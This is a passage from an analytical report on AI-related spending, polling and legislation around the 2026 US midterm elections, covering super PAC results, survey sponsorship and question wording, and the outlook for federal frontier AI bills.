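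AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

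Neither side got much for its money. Leading the Future kept one of its main opponents out of Congress, but voters chose someone with similar views on AI regulation. Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one, but its candidate lost. The race may have made other legislators more cautious about sponsoring AI bills, though Bores told The Intercept that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

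After the primaries, Leading the Future spent little on close races. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of federal records. The most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

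Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but this reflects a strong year for Democrats, who won both chambers, more than it reflects AI policy. A committee's overall win rate also means little, because committees can back candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones.

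In 2024, the year of the spending Callander cites, the cryptocurrency industry claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 it spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won. White argues that these committees influence Congress mainly because legislators fear them, and that such losses reduce that fear.

Democratic campaigns also used the issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor with ads about holding technology companies accountable, and estimated the spending at roughly $60 million. Democrats and their allies had run two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to do the same, but campaigns usually test a message before they spend heavily on it, which suggests this one tested well. The most common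 themes were that data centers raise the cost of living and that companies had bought influence in Washington, though some ads warned of AI's dangers.

Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. But someone who votes against a data center because of electricity bills may not care whether an AI company hires a safety auditor, so a candidate who won by opposing data centers has no clear mandate on safety audits.

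### What the polls measure

Surveys have found for years that most people support AI rules. The size of the majority depends heavily on the question, and often on who paid for the survey.

| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group | 3,128 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop faster |
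| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Pew itself | 5,410 adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| YouGov, late 2025 | Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group opposed to the ban | Registered voters | Should Congress block state AI laws? | 57% oppose, 19% support |
| YouGov, 2024 | Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate sponsored SB 1047 | Registered voters nationwide | Support SB 1047? | 78% support |
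| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | The Chamber, which opposed SB 1047 | Californians | Support SB 1047? | 28% support, 46% oppose |

The Chamber told respondents that SB 1047 could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California. This was misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But opponents in a real campaign would make the same claims, so the result roughly indicates how far support might fall. In the Economic Security Project's survey, four in five respondents said that Newsom should sign the bill, but the sample was national, and most of them could not vote for or against him.

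Gallup's survey is stronger evidence because it used a randomly recruited panel and its question included a tradeoff. But the question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen personal data would have given the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned every group more. This suggests that frontier safety groups and children's groups can campaign together without drawing concern away from each other's issues. The experiment measured concern, though, so it doesn't show whether anyone would change their vote or back a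 particular bill.

There is less evidence about how much voters care. In Gallup's monthly polls through 2025, hardly any Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. Campaign ads in 2026 suggest that interest has grown, but mostly in AI's effects on household costs.

### Why 80 percent support has not produced a law

Gun control is a useful comparison. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favored background checks for all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a bill that extended checks to gun shows and online sales, six votes short of the 60 it needed. In 2016 Nevada voters approved a ballot measure on background checks by less than one percentage point, and Maine voters rejected one. Pollsters had asked people about a short description of the policy, before opponents spent months attacking the details.

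AI rules face the same difficulties. The 80 percent who want "rules" have not chosen between disclosure, audits and a ban, so their support splits once a bill has a text. Few of them would vote against a legislator over the issue, while a company that expects to lose money will hire lobbyists. Public support also cannot force a committee chair or House speaker to schedule a vote, and in September 2026 Speaker Johnson said that safety was up to the companies.

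Public opinion has been more effective in blocking federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The industry needed a bill and had to ask legislators to remove protections in a recorded vote, while the public got what it wanted if nothing passed. Most attempts to change the law fail, which protected state AI laws in 2025 and now makes a federal AI law harder to pass.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. In September, legislators were more willing to regulate AI than before, but were unlikely to do so quickly (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). By the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

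The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). This Congress is almost over, so she will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, when her party takes control of the House. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has asked both parties' leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI at the start of the new Congress (Sen. Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

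Democratic control removes some obstacles, since Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee and Johnson will no longer set the House schedule. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules.
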